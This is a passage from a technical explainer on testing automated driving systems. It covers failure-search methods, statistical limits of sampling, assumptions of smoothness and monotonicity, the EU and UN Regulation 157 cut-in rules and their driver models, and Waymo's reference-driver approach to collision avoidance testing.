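Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, used such a loop to test the planning software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source ADS. They changed the behaviour of the surrounding vehicles between rounds and looked for collisions, cars that stopped moving and trips the ADS did not complete. In 20,635 tests, they found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour, which they traced to 15 root causes. After they repaired four of these, the corresponding problems disappeared.

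About 2.5% of the tests revealed hazardous behaviour. The program repeatedly chose situations similar to those that had already gone badly, so this figure does not estimate how often Apollo behaves hazardously in real situations. For the developers, the 15 causes matter more than the 520 cases, because one fault can produce hundreds of failures.

Warner and colleagues used two search methods on the self-driving truck that had no collisions in 2,000 random runs. Both looked for measurement errors that would make the truck hit the vehicle cutting in. In adaptive stress testing, a program learns by trial and error which of these errors cause a collision, and earns a higher reward for more probable ones. In diffusion-based failure sampling, a generative model repeatedly produces new error patterns and learns from the most dangerous 30%.

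| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

All three rows describe the same truck in the same type of cut-in. The collision share depends almost entirely on how strongly the search is directed toward collisions, so neither 94.6% nor 3.1% is an estimate of risk. Only random sampling supports a conclusion about probability, and only for an assumed level of sensor error. The researchers set this level as an upper limit for a sensor that meets its specification and did not measure a real sensor.

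Adaptive stress testing had the higher collision share, but it tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly, whereas the diffusion method found more varied and more probable failures. The planner was not at fault in four of the nine collisions that the diffusion method found, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could to avoid them.

Results from generators of dangerous traffic need the same caution. In *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), three collision rates in 1,000 simulated runs rose from 1.7–4.5% to 7.9–20%. The increase makes testing more efficient, but the higher rates do not show how dangerous the vehicle is.

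### From a list of failures to a probability

Engineers can estimate the probability of failure from search results if they keep track of how likely each scenario is in traffic. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* describes a way to do this for control systems in general. The method first fits a statistical model to predict where failures are likely. It then uses importance sampling to concentrate on that region, and weights the results to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability.

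Subset simulation also combines searching with estimation by breaking one rare event into a series of more common ones. Engineers draw 1,000 cut-ins from the traffic distribution and keep the 10% in which the cars came closest. From these they generate 1,000 new cut-ins that are at least as dangerous, in the proportions in which such cut-ins occur in traffic, and again keep the worst 10%. If 10% of the cut-ins in the fifth round are collisions, the estimated probability that a cut-in leads to a collision is 0.1⁵, or 10⁻⁵.

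Subset simulation takes about 5,000 runs here, although the relative error is at least 20%. Ordinary random sampling would need about 2 million runs for the same precision. Subset simulation works well if near misses lead gradually to collisions, but it may miss a software fault that causes a sudden failure in an apparently harmless cut-in.

Published research has focused on finding failures. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, reviewed 17 studies with 21 practitioners at a carmaker. The 16 studies that dealt with methods for testing "end-to-end" driving systems all aimed mainly to generate critical scenarios. The practitioners also wanted to know how to argue that testing is complete and how to define "enough testing", questions that a list of failures cannot answer.

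Better sampling has not yet made road testing unnecessary. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce the distance test vehicles must drive. They found that every approach had substantial gaps and none could fully replace road tests.

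## Where parameter sampling falls short

No matter how engineers choose their concrete tests, they leave almost all of the parameter space untested, and the space omits much of what happens on a road. They can extend their results beyond the tested points in several ways, but all of these depend on assumptions about the driving software or about traffic, and researchers have found that some of the assumptions are false.

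### Small failure regions

Suppose that an ADS fails in a fraction *f* of the cut-ins that the engineers might sample. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss the failures is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the zero-event formula for test miles applies, with *f* in place of the death rate. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the engineers need about

*n* = 3 / *f*

tests. Simulated tests are far cheaper than miles, but the number needed grows in the same way as the system gets safer.

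Failures can occupy a tiny part of the parameter space. For example, an ADS might fail only when the gap is within one particular 1-metre band, the relative speed within a 0.5 m/s band and the lateral speed within a 0.05 m/s band. These bands cover 1/75, 1/30 and 1/34 of the ranges used earlier, so the failure region fills about 1/76,500 of the space. If the engineers sample evenly from those ranges, they need about 230,000 tests.

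More parameters can make the region smaller still. If it spans a tenth of each parameter's range, it fills a thousandth of a three-parameter space, and 3,000 tests are enough. Six parameters would take 3 million tests, and twelve would take 3 trillion, or 95 years at 1,000 runs a second. The earlier grid could miss the region altogether, because a tenth of the gap range fits between two of its gap values.

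The fraction *f* also depends on how the engineers sample. A region that fills 1/76,500 of the box might contain one in 1,000 real cut-ins if drivers often choose those gaps and speeds. Sampling from traffic data would then find it with about 3,000 tests. If real cut-ins hardly ever fall in the region, sampling evenly across the box is the better way to find it, although the failure also matters less.

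### Between two passed tests

Engineers can argue that they do not have to sample every region of the parameter space. If the car passes at gaps of 20 and 22 metres, it should also pass at 21. Neurohr and colleagues call this the assumption of smoothness, meaning that a slight change in the parameters leads to only a slight change in the outcome.

With a limit on how quickly the outcome can change, the engineers can prove something about the untested points. Let the outcome be the closest distance between the two cars, and suppose that changing the gap by 1 metre changes this distance by at most *L* metres. If two tests whose gaps differ by *d* metres had closest distances of *m*₁ and *m*₂, then at every gap in between the cars stay at least

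(*m*₁ + *m*₂ − *Ld*) / 2

metres apart. Take an ADS vehicle that closes on the other car at 10 m/s and brakes immediately at 5 m/s². It needs 10 metres to match the other car's speed, so gaps of 13.3 and 21.7 metres leave 3.3 and 11.7 metres to spare. In this simple case *L* is 1, and the formula guarantees at least 3.3 metres throughout. If *L* were 2, the result would be negative and the guarantee would disappear. If the software failed to recognise the other car at gaps between 17 and 18 metres, the outcome would jump and no value of *L* would be large enough.

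A surrogate model applies the same idea statistically. Engineers fit it to the tests they have run and use it to predict the outcome at other points. Each prediction has a margin of error, which is narrow near a test and wider further away, so the model is a good way to decide where to test next. But engineers usually use the same tests to estimate how steeply the outcome changes, so a jump that lies between those tests does not widen the margin.

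Jumps in behaviour between tested values are a particular concern when the software uses machine learning to interpret its sensors. Neurohr and colleagues noted in 2020 that such software can misclassify an object after a minor change in the input. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) described it as generally unclear whether the results of two similar tests also hold for cases between them. In *The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Mori, Liang and colleagues formalised and evaluated the step in which engineers reduce continuous ranges to separate values, and judged the resulting scenarios inadequate for assessing such networks.

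### Harder tests and easier tests

Another way to cover untested points is to assume monotonicity, meaning that a car that passes a hard test will also pass every easier one. A pass at a relative speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 20 metres would then count for every lower relative speed and every longer gap. For a given lateral speed, that one test would cover 53% of the combinations of relative speed and gap.

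Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked this assumption on eight open driving systems in simulation. Each system had to change lanes, merge or cross a junction while another car approached at the speed limit and a stationary vehicle blocked the road beyond. The researchers calculated the shortest distances to these two vehicles at which the tested car could still proceed safely, given how fast it could accelerate and brake. They then increased the distances, which made the task easier.

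Five of the eight systems failed easier tests after passing harder ones. In the affected scenario types, this happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests. The five were all four "end-to-end" AI systems and Baidu Apollo, one of the four systems with separate modules for perception and planning. About 175 random tests would give a 95% chance of finding such a failure, even at the lowest rate. The study does not cover commercial systems, which may behave more consistently.

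An assumption that holds in more than nine tests out of ten is useful for setting priorities, but it cannot support a claim that only one cut-in in 100,000 ends in a collision, because the exceptions could outnumber the collisions by a thousand to one. Engineers can test the assumption by running some of the easier cases. By the 3/*f* rule, however, they would need about 300,000 random tests without an exception to show that exceptions affect fewer than one case in 100,000.

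Li and colleagues conclude that developers should design driving software to be consistent in this sense. They think this is possible in principle for traditional designs but find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee it for end-to-end AI.

### Proof instead of sampling

Formal verification proves a property for all parameter values at once, including those between the sampled ones. For example, a car that brakes at a constant rate *b* from any speed *v* stops within *v*²/(2*b*) metres, so there is no need to test each speed separately. The proof applies to a real car only if the car brakes as the formula describes and detects an obstacle in time.

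Perception is harder to verify because nobody can write a formula for everything a car or a pedestrian might look like. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) combines proof with measurement. An expert lists a finite number of environmental conditions, such as bright and dark lighting, and supplies sensor data for each. The method uses these data to model how often the neural network makes mistakes, then joins this model to a model of the rest of the system. It then calculates an upper limit on the probability of an error over a sequence of changing conditions, even one of unlimited length.

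This improves on testing each condition separately, but the limit depends on the expert's list and data. If the list omits fog, or the data for darkness come only from streets with lighting, the proof does not extend to a foggy or unlit road. Li and colleagues similarly note that methods that calculate every position the vehicles could reach often need simplifications that reduce their accuracy. Neurohr and colleagues doubt whether developers can implement Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model that defines a safe zone around the vehicle, in the real world.

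### Dependent parameters and rare values

An estimate of how often cut-ins lead to collisions also depends on the traffic distribution engineers assume. The simplest choice is to measure each parameter separately and sample them independently. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) describes independent parameters as the easiest case. But real drivers choose their gap, speed and steering together.

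To illustrate the error with invented figures, suppose that 1% of cut-ins have a gap below 10 metres, 10% have a relative speed above 10 m/s and 10% have a lateral speed above 1.5 m/s. Close cut-ins happen mostly in dense traffic, where everyone drives at a similar speed, so only 1% of them have a relative speed above 10 m/s. Drivers who cut into a small gap also tend to move across quickly, so half of the close cut-ins have a lateral speed above 1.5 m/s, whatever their relative speed.

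| Combination | Share if independent | True share | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short gap and high relative speed | 0.1% | 0.01% | 10 times too high |
| Short gap and high lateral speed | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 times too low |
| All three | 0.01% | 0.005% | 2 times too high |

Independent sampling makes the ADS look five times safer than it is if the ADS has trouble with cars that appear close ahead very suddenly, but too dangerous if it has trouble with high closing speeds. The two errors partly cancel in the last row, but only by luck, so that result is not a sign that the method works.

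Engineers can avoid this by estimating all the parameters together. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (2022) presents a method for this based on observed scenarios, using cut-ins as an example. The method starts with data on how quantities such as speed change during each recording, searches for the set of parameters that best describes those changes, and estimates the parameters' probability density.

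A joint estimate needs much more data. If an analyst divides each of three parameters into ten intervals, there are 1,000 cells, and the 174,000 closing lane changes that Zhao and colleagues used average 174 per cell. With six parameters, there are a million cells, most of them empty, and the analyst must fill them by assuming a shape for the distribution.

The same problem affects the extreme values of a single parameter. If 1,000 recorded cut-ins include none with a gap below 5 metres, the true share of such cut-ins could still be as high as 0.3%, by the zero-event formula. Even with 174,000 recordings, a kind of cut-in that never appeared could make up one in 58,000. Cut-ins rarer than this are often the ones that cause collisions, but their estimated frequency depends on the fitted curve, and there is too little data to check whether the curve is right.

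Putze and colleagues work with scenarios defined by constraints, for example on distance and relative speed together, and use a solver to find values that satisfy all of them. This rules out impossible combinations but does not show how common the possible ones are. A more direct safeguard is to repeat the calculation with several distributions that fit the data equally well and publish the range of results. With importance sampling, this may not require new simulations, because changing the assumed traffic distribution changes only the weights. If the estimated crash rate varies by a factor of ten, the engineers need more traffic data, because further test runs will not narrow that range.

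Neurohr and colleagues observe that engineers who select test values by how common they are assume that common scenarios matter most for the safety argument. That assumption may be reasonable for estimating an average crash rate, but it can leave rare and dangerous combinations untested.

### What the parameter list leaves out

These methods vary only the parameters that someone has specified. Neurohr and colleagues point out that a search for dangerous scenarios can reveal only dangers that those parameters influence and that the simulator calculates correctly. For example, a search over gap, relative speed and lateral speed will never reveal that the ADS has trouble with silver cars in low sun.

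Traffic scenarios normally omit camera position as a parameter. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) tested driving models with the camera higher, tilted or 1 metre further along the vehicle. Its proposed method handled changes in height and tilt better than the model it built on, but both planned worse paths after the 1-metre shift. A third system, trained on artificially altered viewpoints, handled all the changes best. Moving driving software to a different car changes the camera's position and angle even if the traffic stays the same.

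Some details that ought to be irrelevant also affect the outcome. Li and colleagues report that driving systems can pass a test but fail it after testers rotate the whole arrangement of vehicles on the map, keeping every distance and speed the same. In another test, the LMDrive system merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass. Waiting is safe, but a result for one approaching car therefore does not carry over to two.

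Occlusion is easier to include once someone has thought of it. Putze and colleagues show a scenario in which a cyclist crosses the road from behind a row of three parked vehicles. The scenario is described in a visual language, and a computer can generate concrete tests from the description. Including occlusion adds parameters, such as the size and spacing of the parked vehicles, which enlarges the space to search.

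### Other drivers who do not react

In a real merge, drivers respond to each other. One slows slightly, another takes the space, and both adjust if they have misunderstood each other. Many test programs instead have the surrounding cars follow a fixed path whatever the ADS does. Li and colleagues collected studies of who was to blame for the resulting collisions. In one set of 1,109 collisions, the other cars drove at constant speed from random starting positions and were responsible for every collision.

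Making the other cars react does not solve the problem by itself. The testing program AV-Fuzzer uses reactive cars, and a manual analysis found that they had caused 151 of its 192 collisions. If such a car swerves into the ADS in a way that no person would, the collision is weak evidence about both the ADS and real traffic. Conversely, a simulation in which drivers always give way would miss collisions that happen when two real drivers each expect the other to yield.

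### What happened just before

A concrete scenario usually starts with each vehicle at a given position and speed. Engineers assume that these values describe everything that matters about the past. Li and colleagues tested this assumption by restarting a scenario from a point that the car had already passed through successfully.

In one test, the Carla simulator's driving system started at 5 m/s, about 11 metres before a crossing, and got through ahead of an approaching car. The researchers then started a second test 2.7 metres into the same manoeuvre, with the speeds and positions that the first test had reached at that point. The system accelerated less and collided. All eight systems were inconsistent in this way when accelerating, and seven were inconsistent when braking.

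Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when the test began at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. A car at 27.5 m/s covers 26 metres in just under a second, so a delay before the brakes reach full force could explain the difference. If so, testers could add the state of the brakes to the parameters. But software that stores earlier images or plans has many more such internal states, and testers may be unable to see or set them. A test in which a car cuts in during steady driving therefore may not show how the ADS would respond to the same cut-in just after swerving around debris.

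### How realistic generated collisions are

In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi measured how closely generated scenarios resemble real ones by comparing 1,049 simulated collisions from DeepScenario, a public collection, with 282 real collisions that companies in California had reported as happening while their cars were driving themselves. The simulated car ran Apollo on a map of San Francisco, and the generator had searched for dangerous situations.

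| | Simulated collisions | Real collisions |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 49% | 5% |
| In the dark, with street lights | 50% | 33% |
| With roadworks, potholes or other unusual road conditions | 0% | 3% |
| Rear-end | 41% | 63% |
| Sideswipe | 35% | 17% |
| With a pedestrian | 10% | 0.4% |
| Other types, such as with a cyclist | 0% | 4% |

The generator was designed to use rain and darkness about half the time, which suits a search for failures but not an estimate of crash rates. The real collision figures are also biased. It rained on about 19% of days in San Francisco in 2023, and the low share of collisions in rain may only mean that companies tested less in wet weather.

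The zeros in the table matter more. DeepScenario included no cyclists, so no amount of sampling would have produced a collision with one. It also included no roadworks, which its lead author confirmed the simulator did not support.

The simulated collisions contain 24 different combinations of weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and collision type. They look realistic by this measure, because 17 of these combinations also occur among the real collisions. But the real collisions contain 40 combinations, so 23 have no simulated counterpart. The comparison is also very coarse. Two rear-end collisions on a dry road in daylight count as identical even if one involved a stationary lorry and the other a motorcycle that braked suddenly.

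### Replaying recorded drives

Recordings of real drives contain many of the details that a parameter list omits, such as glare, dirty vehicles, half-hidden pedestrians and drivers who hesitate. Engineers can run each new software version on the sensor data from every earlier drive and examine what it detects and decides, without driving those miles again.

A recording does not respond to changes in the car's behaviour. If the new software brakes 1 m/s² harder than the recorded car did, the car should be 2 metres further back after two seconds, but the recording still shows the view from the old position. A recorded driver behind the car will not slow down, so the replay may show a rear-end collision that a real person would have avoided.

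Engineers call this kind of test open-loop because the software's decisions do not affect what it sees next, as they would in a closed-loop test. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, observe that end-to-end models perform strongly in open-loop tests but often suffer cascading errors in closed-loop ones. A small steering error moves the car slightly off its usual path, which makes the view less familiar and the next error larger. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) similarly notes that open-loop improvements often do not make closed-loop driving safer.

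Some simulators close the loop by redrawing recorded scenes from the car's new position. The redrawn images keep much of the real appearance, but they need checking like those of any simulator, and engineers must still model how the other drivers would have reacted. The recordings may also come from different sensors than those on the car being tested. Betschinske and colleagues discuss using data from older vehicles to estimate how often an emergency braking system would act on a false warning. They find that the estimate may be biased unless engineers can show that the old and new data are equivalent, and no established method exists to correct for a difference.

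Replay works best for testing perception and less well for testing what the whole car would have done. It also covers only situations that the recording vehicles met.

### A million cut-ins

All the tests discussed so far could belong to one functional scenario. To see what they contribute to a claim about the whole vehicle, write the crash rate as a sum over scenario types:

crashes per hour = *λ*₁*p*₁ + *λ*₂*p*₂ + … + *λ*ₖ*p*ₖ

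Here *λ* is each type's exposure per hour, and *p* is the probability that an encounter of that type ends in a crash. Tests of cut-ins help estimate *p* only for cut-ins.

Suppose the ADS meets two cut-ins an hour and completes a million realistic simulated cut-ins without a collision. With 95% confidence, cut-ins cause at most 6 crashes per million hours. Nine million more collision-free tests would lower this limit to 0.6. Now suppose the catalogue omits a scenario type that occurs once in 10,000 hours, and the ADS crashes in one in ten of these encounters. This type alone causes 10 crashes per million hours, and the ten million cut-in tests do not measure that risk.

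Some evidence from one scenario applies to another. If the cut-in tests show that the car brakes promptly once it has detected an obstacle, that result is also useful for assessing how it handles a pedestrian crossing. But the tests don't show that the software can detect a pedestrian in a dark coat or predict whether the person will step off the kerb.

Large test sets often contain less variety than their size suggests. Li and colleagues describe 330 generated scenarios, 52 of which ended in an accident. Only four of those accidents were distinct, and the other 48 repeated them with changes to objects that should not have affected the driving. The ten maps supplied with the Carla simulator contain just two roundabouts, so a program that picks routes at random will seldom test one. DeepScenario covers all 24 possible combinations of two kinds of weather, two kinds of lighting and six collision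 types, so further runs with the same settings would have added almost nothing new on those attributes.

Combinations of conditions are also easy to overlook. According to Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, engineers usually argue that their tests cover each factor separately, or two or three factors together. A manufacturer could therefore report tests with rain, darkness, cyclists and parked vans even if no single test included all four.

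Researchers have started to reward variety in their tests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, argue that concentrating on situations already close to a collision leaves many other hazards unexplored. Their program first looks for conflicts between road users, then alters them to produce collisions. On Apollo, it found up to 12 types of collision in one run, twice as many as the best earlier methods, with fewer simulations. Putze and colleagues judge a set of tests by how much the vehicles' paths differ, so near copies add little. Their measure compares tests only within one class of scenario, so it cannot show that a whole class is missing.

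When the number of tests is fixed, covering more scenario types leaves fewer tests for each. A manufacturer that runs 20,000 cut-in tests without a failure could show that the failure probability in cut-ins is below 0.015%. If it instead ran 100 tests in each of 200 scenario types, again without a failure, it could show only that the probability is below 3% in each. A limit of 3% is far too high for cut-ins, which occur every hour. For a type that the vehicle meets once in 100,000 hours, the same limit corresponds to at most 0.3 failures per million hours. The number of tests each type needs therefore depends on how often the vehicle meets it and how severe the harm would be.

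## How performance in a scenario type is judged

Each cut-in simulation records speeds, distances and any collision. To judge a vehicle's performance in cut-ins from thousands of these records, an assessor must decide what counts as a failure in a single run and how many failures a safe vehicle may have.

### Rules for each run and limits on rates

Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, proposed a method that regulators could use for both decisions. They developed it for MUSICC, a British project that built a trial scenario database for vehicle approval. People could not review so many runs by hand, so a program scores each one against two kinds of rule.

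Prescriptive rules must hold in every run. For example, if all other road users behave reasonably, the ADS must not collide with any of them. One violation fails the entire ADS, because it reveals a flaw in the design. Risk-based rules limit how often bad outcomes may happen. They cover lesser faults, such as leaving too little room, and collisions that begin with someone else's unreasonable behaviour, since even a good driver cannot always avoid these collisions. The program gives each outcome a severity level, and whether the ADS passes depends on how often each level occurs.

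The rule that applies to a collision in a cut-in depends on the scenario's parameters. A driver who cuts in 60 metres ahead is probably behaving reasonably, but one who cuts in 5 metres ahead is not, so the scoring rules must state which cut-ins count as reasonable.

Under the risk-based rules, each functional scenario gets its own verdict. The regulator sets a limit *a*, the highest acceptable rate per hour of outcomes at a given severity or worse. If the vehicle meets the scenario *λ* times an hour, the acceptable share of runs with such an outcome is

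*a* / *λ*

Suppose the limit is one serious crash per million hours. If cut-ins occur twice an hour, at most one in 2 million may end in a serious crash, and the manufacturer needs 6 million runs without a serious crash to show this by the zero-event formula. For a scenario that occurs once in 10,000 hours, the acceptable share is one in 100, and 300 such runs are enough. Without the words "or worse", an ADS that was about to fail for driving too close to other cars could improve its score by hitting them.

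The runs within a functional scenario must follow the distribution found in traffic, but engineers can choose how many to run for each scenario. How they divide traffic into scenarios can also affect the verdict. If they split cut-ins into left and right cut-ins, each has a lower exposure than the two combined, so the acceptable share of runs that end in a crash goes up. Myers and Saigol say scenarios need a suitable level of detail but do not set one.

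An assessor can require proof that an ADS is safe or proof that it is unsafe. In the first case, the assessor assumes that the crash rate is at or above the limit, and passes the ADS only if as few crashes as were observed would then be improbable. In the second, the assessor assumes that the rate is at or below the limit, and fails the ADS only if as many crashes as were observed would be improbable. In Myers and Saigol's example, the limit is one crash in 10 million runs, and the ADS completes 10 million runs. The table gives the probabilities for an ADS exactly at the limit.

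| Serious crashes | Chance of this many or fewer | Chance of this many or more | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 100% | Undecided |
| 1 | 74% | 63% | Undecided |
| 2 | 92% | 26% | Undecided |
| 3 | 98% | 8% | Undecided |
| 4 | 99.6% | 2% | Worse than the limit |

Myers and Saigol give 18% for two crashes, but that is the chance of exactly two. If the regulator required proof that an ADS is dangerous before failing it, an ADS with three crashes would pass, even though it crashed three times as often as the limit allows. An ADS with no crashes would fail if the regulator required proof of safety, and would need about 30 million runs without a crash to pass. Where serious crashes are too rare to measure, Myers and Saigol suggest counting lesser events such as reduced safety margins. Like the use of minor crashes in road tests, this relies on an uncertain link between minor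 and serious events.

### The EU cut-in rule

The European Commission's regulation contains a prescriptive rule for cut-ins. The ADS must avoid a collision if, when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres inside the lane, the time to collision satisfies

TTC > *v*ᵣₑₗ / (2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

Here *v*ᵣₑₗ is the relative speed, and *β* is the maximum deceleration of the ADS vehicle, which the regulation sets at 6 m/s². The vehicle has *ρ* = 0.1 seconds to start emergency braking and another *τ* = 0.3 seconds to reach full deceleration.

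The formula follows from the distance the vehicle needs to slow to the other vehicle's speed, not to a stop. At full braking this takes *v*ᵣₑₗ/*β* seconds, and the closing speed averages half of *v*ᵣₑₗ, so the gap shrinks by *v*ᵣₑₗ²/(2*β*). Before braking starts, the gap shrinks by *v*ᵣₑₗ*ρ*. While the braking force builds up evenly, the vehicle loses as much speed as if full braking had begun halfway through the build-up, which adds *v*ᵣₑₗ*τ*/2. This approximation overstates the distance by about 2 centimetres. Dividing the total by *v*ᵣₑₗ gives the formula.

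At 60 km/h, or 16.67 m/s, the three terms are 1.39, 0.10 and 0.15 seconds, which add up to 1.64 seconds. The formula reproduces all 12 times in the regulation's table. The gaps below follow from those times.

| Relative speed | TTC limit | Gap at that limit | TTC limit with standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 1.3 m | 0.74 s |
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 4.0 m | 1.32 s |
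| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 7.9 m | 1.90 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 13.1 m | 2.47 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.41 s | 19.5 m | 3.05 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 27.3 m | 3.63 s |

The last column assumes a build-up time of 0.12 seconds and a deceleration of only 2.4 m/s², since hard braking could throw standing passengers to the floor.

In the running example, the relative speed is 10 m/s, so the limit is 1.08 seconds. The cut-in that starts with a 30-metre gap has a TTC of 2.7 seconds at the 30-centimetre point, so the ADS must avoid a collision. If the gap starts at 10 metres, the TTC is 0.7 seconds, so the rule does not require avoidance. Even then, the ADS may switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity only if the manufacturer can show that this is safer.

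The rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the cut-in, so it does not cover a motorcycle that emerges from behind a lorry half a second before entering the lane. The rule also applies in bad weather. A car that could brake at only 3 m/s² on snow would need a TTC of 3.0 seconds at 60 km/h instead of 1.64, so it would have to drive more slowly or stay off snowy roads. Manufacturers may use other parameters if they document them and show that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk.

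UN Regulation 157, published by the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), has a similar rule for Level 3 systems that drive on motorways. It is slightly more lenient because it replaces *ρ* + *τ*/2, which is 0.25 seconds, with 0.35 seconds. The formula also applies only if the other car's sideways movement, and not just the car itself, was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has to move 1.15 metres to reach the 30-centimetre point. If it moves sideways faster than 1.6 m/s, it gets there in less than 0.72 seconds, and the formula does not apply however large the gap is.

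### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

Where its specific rules do not apply, Regulation 157 requires the ADS to minimise risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". An annex provides two computer models of such a driver as guidance. The assessor simulates one of these models in the same situation as the ADS. If the model avoids a collision, the situation counts as preventable, and the ADS should avoid the collision too.

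Performance model 1 does not respond to the other car until it has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The model then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and it brakes only if the TTC is below 2 seconds. Its deceleration reaches 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 seconds.

Performance model 2 predicts whether the other car will enter its path before it has driven past. If so, it checks whether the gap would be long enough if the other car braked suddenly, and whether a collision is imminent at the present speeds. It brakes gently, at up to 4 m/s², if the gap is too short but no collision is imminent, and at up to 6 m/s² if one is. Braking begins after 0.75 seconds and is harder when the gap is shorter.

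Both models avoid a collision in the 30-metre cut-in. Model 2 starts braking gently just before the other car reaches the lane marking, when the gap is about 31 metres. Model 1 does not brake until the gap has shrunk to 20 metres, and then brakes hard.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from a US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each case, a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the movements of both cars, removed the driver's braking and let each model respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

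| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model braked | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the driver | 27 | 10 |
| Median difference from the driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Model 1 crashed when the other car moved sideways quickly, because its reaction time is the same however urgent the situation is. Model 2 braked more than 2 seconds before the driver in five cases, and once reacted to a car that was still two lanes away.

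The sample contains no cases in which the human driver crashed. This favours the humans, but probably only slightly, since only three of the 685 cut-ins in the original selection were crashes. Olleja and colleagues also left out distracted drivers, but two thirds of the remaining drivers were under 35, and drivers who noticed the danger early might not have needed to brake hard enough to enter the data. The researchers think the group was no better than average, so a competent and careful driver should have reacted at least as early. If they are right, an ADS could match model 1 and still crash where an ordinary attentive person would not.

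### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo uses its own reference driver, a model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. No real person drives like this all the time. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company compares its software with this model before it removes the human driver in a new area.

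Waymo's researchers fitted the model's response time to data from real drivers who were watching the road. The response time is a fixed amount plus a share of the time the surprising event takes to unfold. The model therefore reacts faster to a sudden swerve than to a slow drift, unlike model 1 in the UN regulation. The simulator then tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, whereas a person would have to choose without knowing the outcome. Waymo also sets a faster response for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the standard stricter.

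The tests cover urgent conflicts that another road user starts. For San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 concrete scenarios, 48% of them with pedestrians or cyclists, and sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict and the other party involved. Scenarios in which the reference driver always or never avoids a collision cannot separate good performance from bad. Engineers therefore vary the reference driver's response time and add scenarios to any group in which this does not significantly change the number of collisions.

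To pass, the software must have no more collisions than the reference driver in each group, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. "Likely" means an estimated probability of at least 5% for collisions between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Since the software must pass in every group, good results with cars cannot make up for bad results with cyclists. Waymo's software passed, but Kusano and colleagues do not give the number of collisions.

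The software may hit someone whom the reference driver would have avoided if it does better elsewhere in the same group of scenarios. The UN regulation is stricter on this point because it applies its definition of a preventable crash to each situation separately. Waymo also does not weight its scenarios by how often they occur, so the results cannot give a crash rate.

Waymo checked its scenario library against road tests with a safety driver. It reviewed 419 simulated collisions that might have followed if the safety driver had not taken over, all in conflicts that someone else had started. The library had no counterpart for 106 of them, and engineers added scenarios to cover these.

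Waymo defends its choice of reference driver with simulations of real fatal crashes. Researchers put the reference driver model in the place of the driver who had to respond to the other's mistake, and it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. In the same role, Waymo's software avoided 82% of the crashes in the Chandler reconstructions described earlier. The first figure measures injury risk and the second measures crashes avoided, so they can't be used to tell whether the model or the software did better.

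### What "preventable" means

Whether a crash counts as preventable depends on the driver model used, and the standards disagree even about simple cut-ins. At a relative speed of 10 m/s, the EU formula requires the ADS to avoid a collision if the TTC is above 1.08 seconds. With the car and lane widths used above, model 1 needs a TTC of 1.33 seconds to avoid a collision if the other car moves sideways at 1 m/s. At half that sideways speed, it needs only 0.56 seconds, because model 1 then starts braking before the other car reaches the 30-centimetre point. An ADS that hit the slowly drifting car at a TTC of 0.8 seconds would therefore satisfy the EU formula, although model 1 would have avoided the collision. For the faster cut-in at a TTC of 1.2 seconds, the formula requires the ADS to avoid a collision that model 1 could not.

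Olleja and colleagues object to both UN models. Model 1 classes crashes as unpreventable in situations where real drivers avoided them. Model 2 may class a crash as preventable even if no careful human could have avoided it, because the model could slow down when another car drifts harmlessly and then, by luck, be far enough back when that car suddenly cuts in.

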